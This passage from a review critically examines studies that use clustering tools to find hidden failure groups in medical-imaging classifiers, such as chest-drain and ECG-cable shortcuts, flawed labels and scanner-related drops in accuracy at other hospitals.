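Researchers had known about the drain problem for years when Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, ran a clustering tool on pneumothorax classifiers for two datasets, ChestX-ray14 and Stanford's CheXpert. The tool clusters the classifier's activations, as PlaneSpot does, and ranks the groups by how far the classifier's confidence is from the right answer. They found the problem again in both datasets. The classifier was more confident of a pneumothorax when a drain was present, regardless of the patient's sex or whether the patient had a pneumothorax.

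They used this to explain a long-known difference in classifier accuracy between men and women. In CheXpert, 23.0% of the men without a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 14.7% of the women. The AUC differed significantly between the sexes on the natural mix of patients ($p < 0.001$), but not after the researchers equalised the share with drains ($p > 0.1$). They conclude that drains cause a large part of the gap. That is plausible, but a non-significant difference doesn't prove there is no difference, and they acknowledge that the patients' other illnesses might also play a role.

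The tool suggested a new blindspot for atelectasis, a partial collapse of lung tissue. Olesen and colleagues noticed ECG cables (the wires of a heart monitor) in some groups and labelled 100 images from each of the best and worst groups. Among patients without atelectasis, cables appeared in 95% of the worst group and 10% of the best. Among those with atelectasis, they appeared in 50% of the worst group and 99% of the best. A classifier that used cables as a sign of disease would produce this pattern. But the labels cover only the best and worst groups, so the error rate on all patients with cables is unknown. The labellers were also not medical experts.

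*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) extended the team's earlier work on recorded attributes. The team studied a classifier that detects an enlarged heart. They fitted a version of Domino on one part of CheXpert, applied it to another part, and compared 15 discovered groups with the patients' records. The classifier's sensitivity was 47% overall. It ranged from 10% to 98% across the discovered groups, but only from 39% to 60% across groups defined by the records.

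As in their earlier study, the tool formed its groups partly from the classifier's predictions, which widens the range of results across groups. In the group with 10% sensitivity, high body mass index (BMI) and male sex were unusually common. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that hospitals could flag patients with these characteristics for manual assessment, but their table of records doesn't support this. Sensitivity was 47% for all patients with a BMI over 40 and 48% for all men, about the same as overall. The classifier was less accurate on the patients with a high BMI (81% against 87%), but not because it missed more of their enlarged hearts. In a second run, patients in a group with 17% sensitivity tended to be older, but sensitivity for everyone over 60 was 45%. Nobody measured sensitivity for obese men specifically, so they could still be a smaller blindspot.

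Several groups had no explanation in the records. Two groups of X-rays taken from the side had similar records but differed by 6 points in accuracy. The tool can't show whether the two groups differ in a way a radiologist would recognise.

### Combining images, reports and metadata

Besides the X-ray itself, a hospital usually has the radiologist's report and metadata such as the direction from which the image was taken. *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) uses the report and metadata both to group images and to describe the groups.

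The method first turns the metadata into short sentences. BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on biomedical images and text, then embeds the image, the report and those sentences. The method joins the three embeddings with equal weight, then shortens and clusters the result as Domino does. To describe a group, it looks for words that are more typical of the group's misclassified images than of correctly classified images of the same class. For each word $t$ it computes

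$$DS(t) = \mu_{\text{err}}(t) - \mu_{\text{ref}}(t)$$

where each $\mu$ is the word's average TF-IDF score, which is high for a word that is frequent in one text but rare in the others. Using the same class for comparison keeps the diagnosis itself from topping the list. Finally, BiomedCLIP checks whether the word matches the misclassified images better than the correct ones. This check isn't independent, because the same model produced the embeddings for the clustering.

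Liu and colleagues tested only planted failures, all on MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital:

- a pneumothorax classifier trained on data in which supporting devices, such as tubes, usually went with the absence of disease, the reverse of the drain problem in real hospitals;
- an enlarged-heart classifier that saw almost no positive cases photographed from the side;
- a classifier for abnormal findings in which 30% of the positive frontal images had the wrong label.

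The evaluation used 100 small classifiers for each failure, each trained on 1,000 images, and required an accuracy gap of at least 10%. The failing group always made up 20% of the 300 test images. The scores are precision-at-10 for the best of up to five groups. The baseline is the share of all misclassified images that have the planted attribute, without clustering.

| Information used | Devices | Side views | Wrong labels |
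|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.567 | 0.621 | 0.667 |
| Image and metadata | 0.638 | 0.761 | 0.687 |
| Image, report and metadata | 0.568 | 0.742 | 0.513 |
| Report only | 0.578 | 0.736 | 0.687 |
| Metadata only | 0.538 | 0.909 | 0.364 |
| Report and metadata | 0.551 | 0.852 | 0.744 |
| Baseline | 0.472 | 0.301 | 0.672 |

Using all three sources clearly beat the image alone for only one of the failures, and was clearly worse for another. Adding only the metadata to the image helped every time. The high scores for side views are less impressive because the metadata include the view, so an analyst who compared accuracy by view would have found that failure without any clustering. With wrong labels, three of the seven combinations tested beat the baseline, and metadata alone produced no usable group in more than half the runs.

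The words were often helpful. For the first failure, the method returned "tube" and "line", and for the second, "lateral", the term for a side view. For the third, it returned "portable". Portable machines take frontal X-rays, so the word is a clue to the planted failure, but a reader could easily conclude that the portable machine was the problem. The researchers did not test the method on a naturally occurring failure or at a second hospital, and no clinician judged the words.

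### What the records leave out

Reports and metadata let analysts test a hypothesis on thousands of X-rays without labelling them by hand, but they contain only what somebody wrote down. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues give the example of the bone X-rays, whose original labels came from radiologists' routine work. A radiologist's later review of the images showed that the labels had marked 92% of those with fractures as abnormal, but only 60% of those with degenerative joint disease. This is probably because radiologists often leave out findings that don't matter for the patient's care. An analyst who used such labels to find a classifier's errors would count some of the radiologists' omissions as the classifier's errors.

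ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert also came without drain labels, so researchers had to add them. For *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), two data science students with no experience of medical imaging labelled the CheXpert images and discarded those on which they couldn't agree. For *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023), radiologists listed terms for drains, such as "pigtail catheter", and software searched the MIMIC-CXR reports for them. A network trained on those labels then labelled the ChestX-ray14 images, and the results closely reproduced those of Oakden-Rayner and colleagues. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) describes a drain detector with an AUC of 0.84 on only 60 test images. The researchers kept only the detector's most confident labels, which probably favours images with obvious drains.

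Specialists also know which distinctions to record. One classifier found 98.1% of hip fractures overall but 90.0% of those with subtle signs. Measuring this blindspot required a radiologist to mark which fractures were subtle. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* links missed abnormalities in mammograms to architectural distortion, a disturbance in the pattern of breast tissue. The link remained after the researchers accounted for breast density, race and age.

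General embeddings can miss such features. When Bissoto and colleagues replaced CLIP with BiomedCLIP, 4 of the 15 groups were associated with lung diseases, compared with none before, but the link with BMI disappeared. The range of accuracy across groups hardly changed. The choice of embedding therefore affected how an analyst would describe the failures more than how severe they looked.

### Moving to another hospital

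A classifier's overall score can change between hospitals even if it performs the same on every kind of patient. If its AUC were 0.94 for pneumothorax patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without, as on the NIH images, its overall AUC would be about 0.91 at a hospital where 80% of pneumothorax patients have a drain and about 0.79 in an emergency department where 10% do. Drain rates vary even within one dataset. In the annotations Olesen and colleagues used for ChestX-ray14, 49.5% of men and 42.8% of women with a pneumothorax had a drain, far below the 80% in the 2020 study. The two sets of labels cover different images and came from different people, and either difference could explain the gap.

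Equipment can matter too. In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) grouped X-rays by their mix of fine detail and broad, gradual changes in brightness, rather than by what the images show. This profile depends partly on the scanner and its software. They trained classifiers for three conditions on Stanford images and tested them on images from a Boston hospital, the NIH and Spain. For each condition and test site, they pooled the images with unusual profiles, which fell into clusters of fewer than 10 images.

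The AUC on these pooled images was lower than on the site's test set in seven of nine comparisons, by up to 0.209, and slightly higher in the other two. The AUC for fluid around the lungs in the NIH images was 0.645, compared with 0.835 overall. Splitting the same images by age, sex or view never gave an AUC below 0.824. Halimi and colleagues, who work for a company that develops X-ray software, could not attribute the differences to anything visible or to the patients' demographics. They give no margins of error, and even a drop this large could be partly chance in a small group.

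The unusual group did about as well as the others on the Stanford test images. If the failure is real, a tool that searched only images from the training hospital could not have found it.
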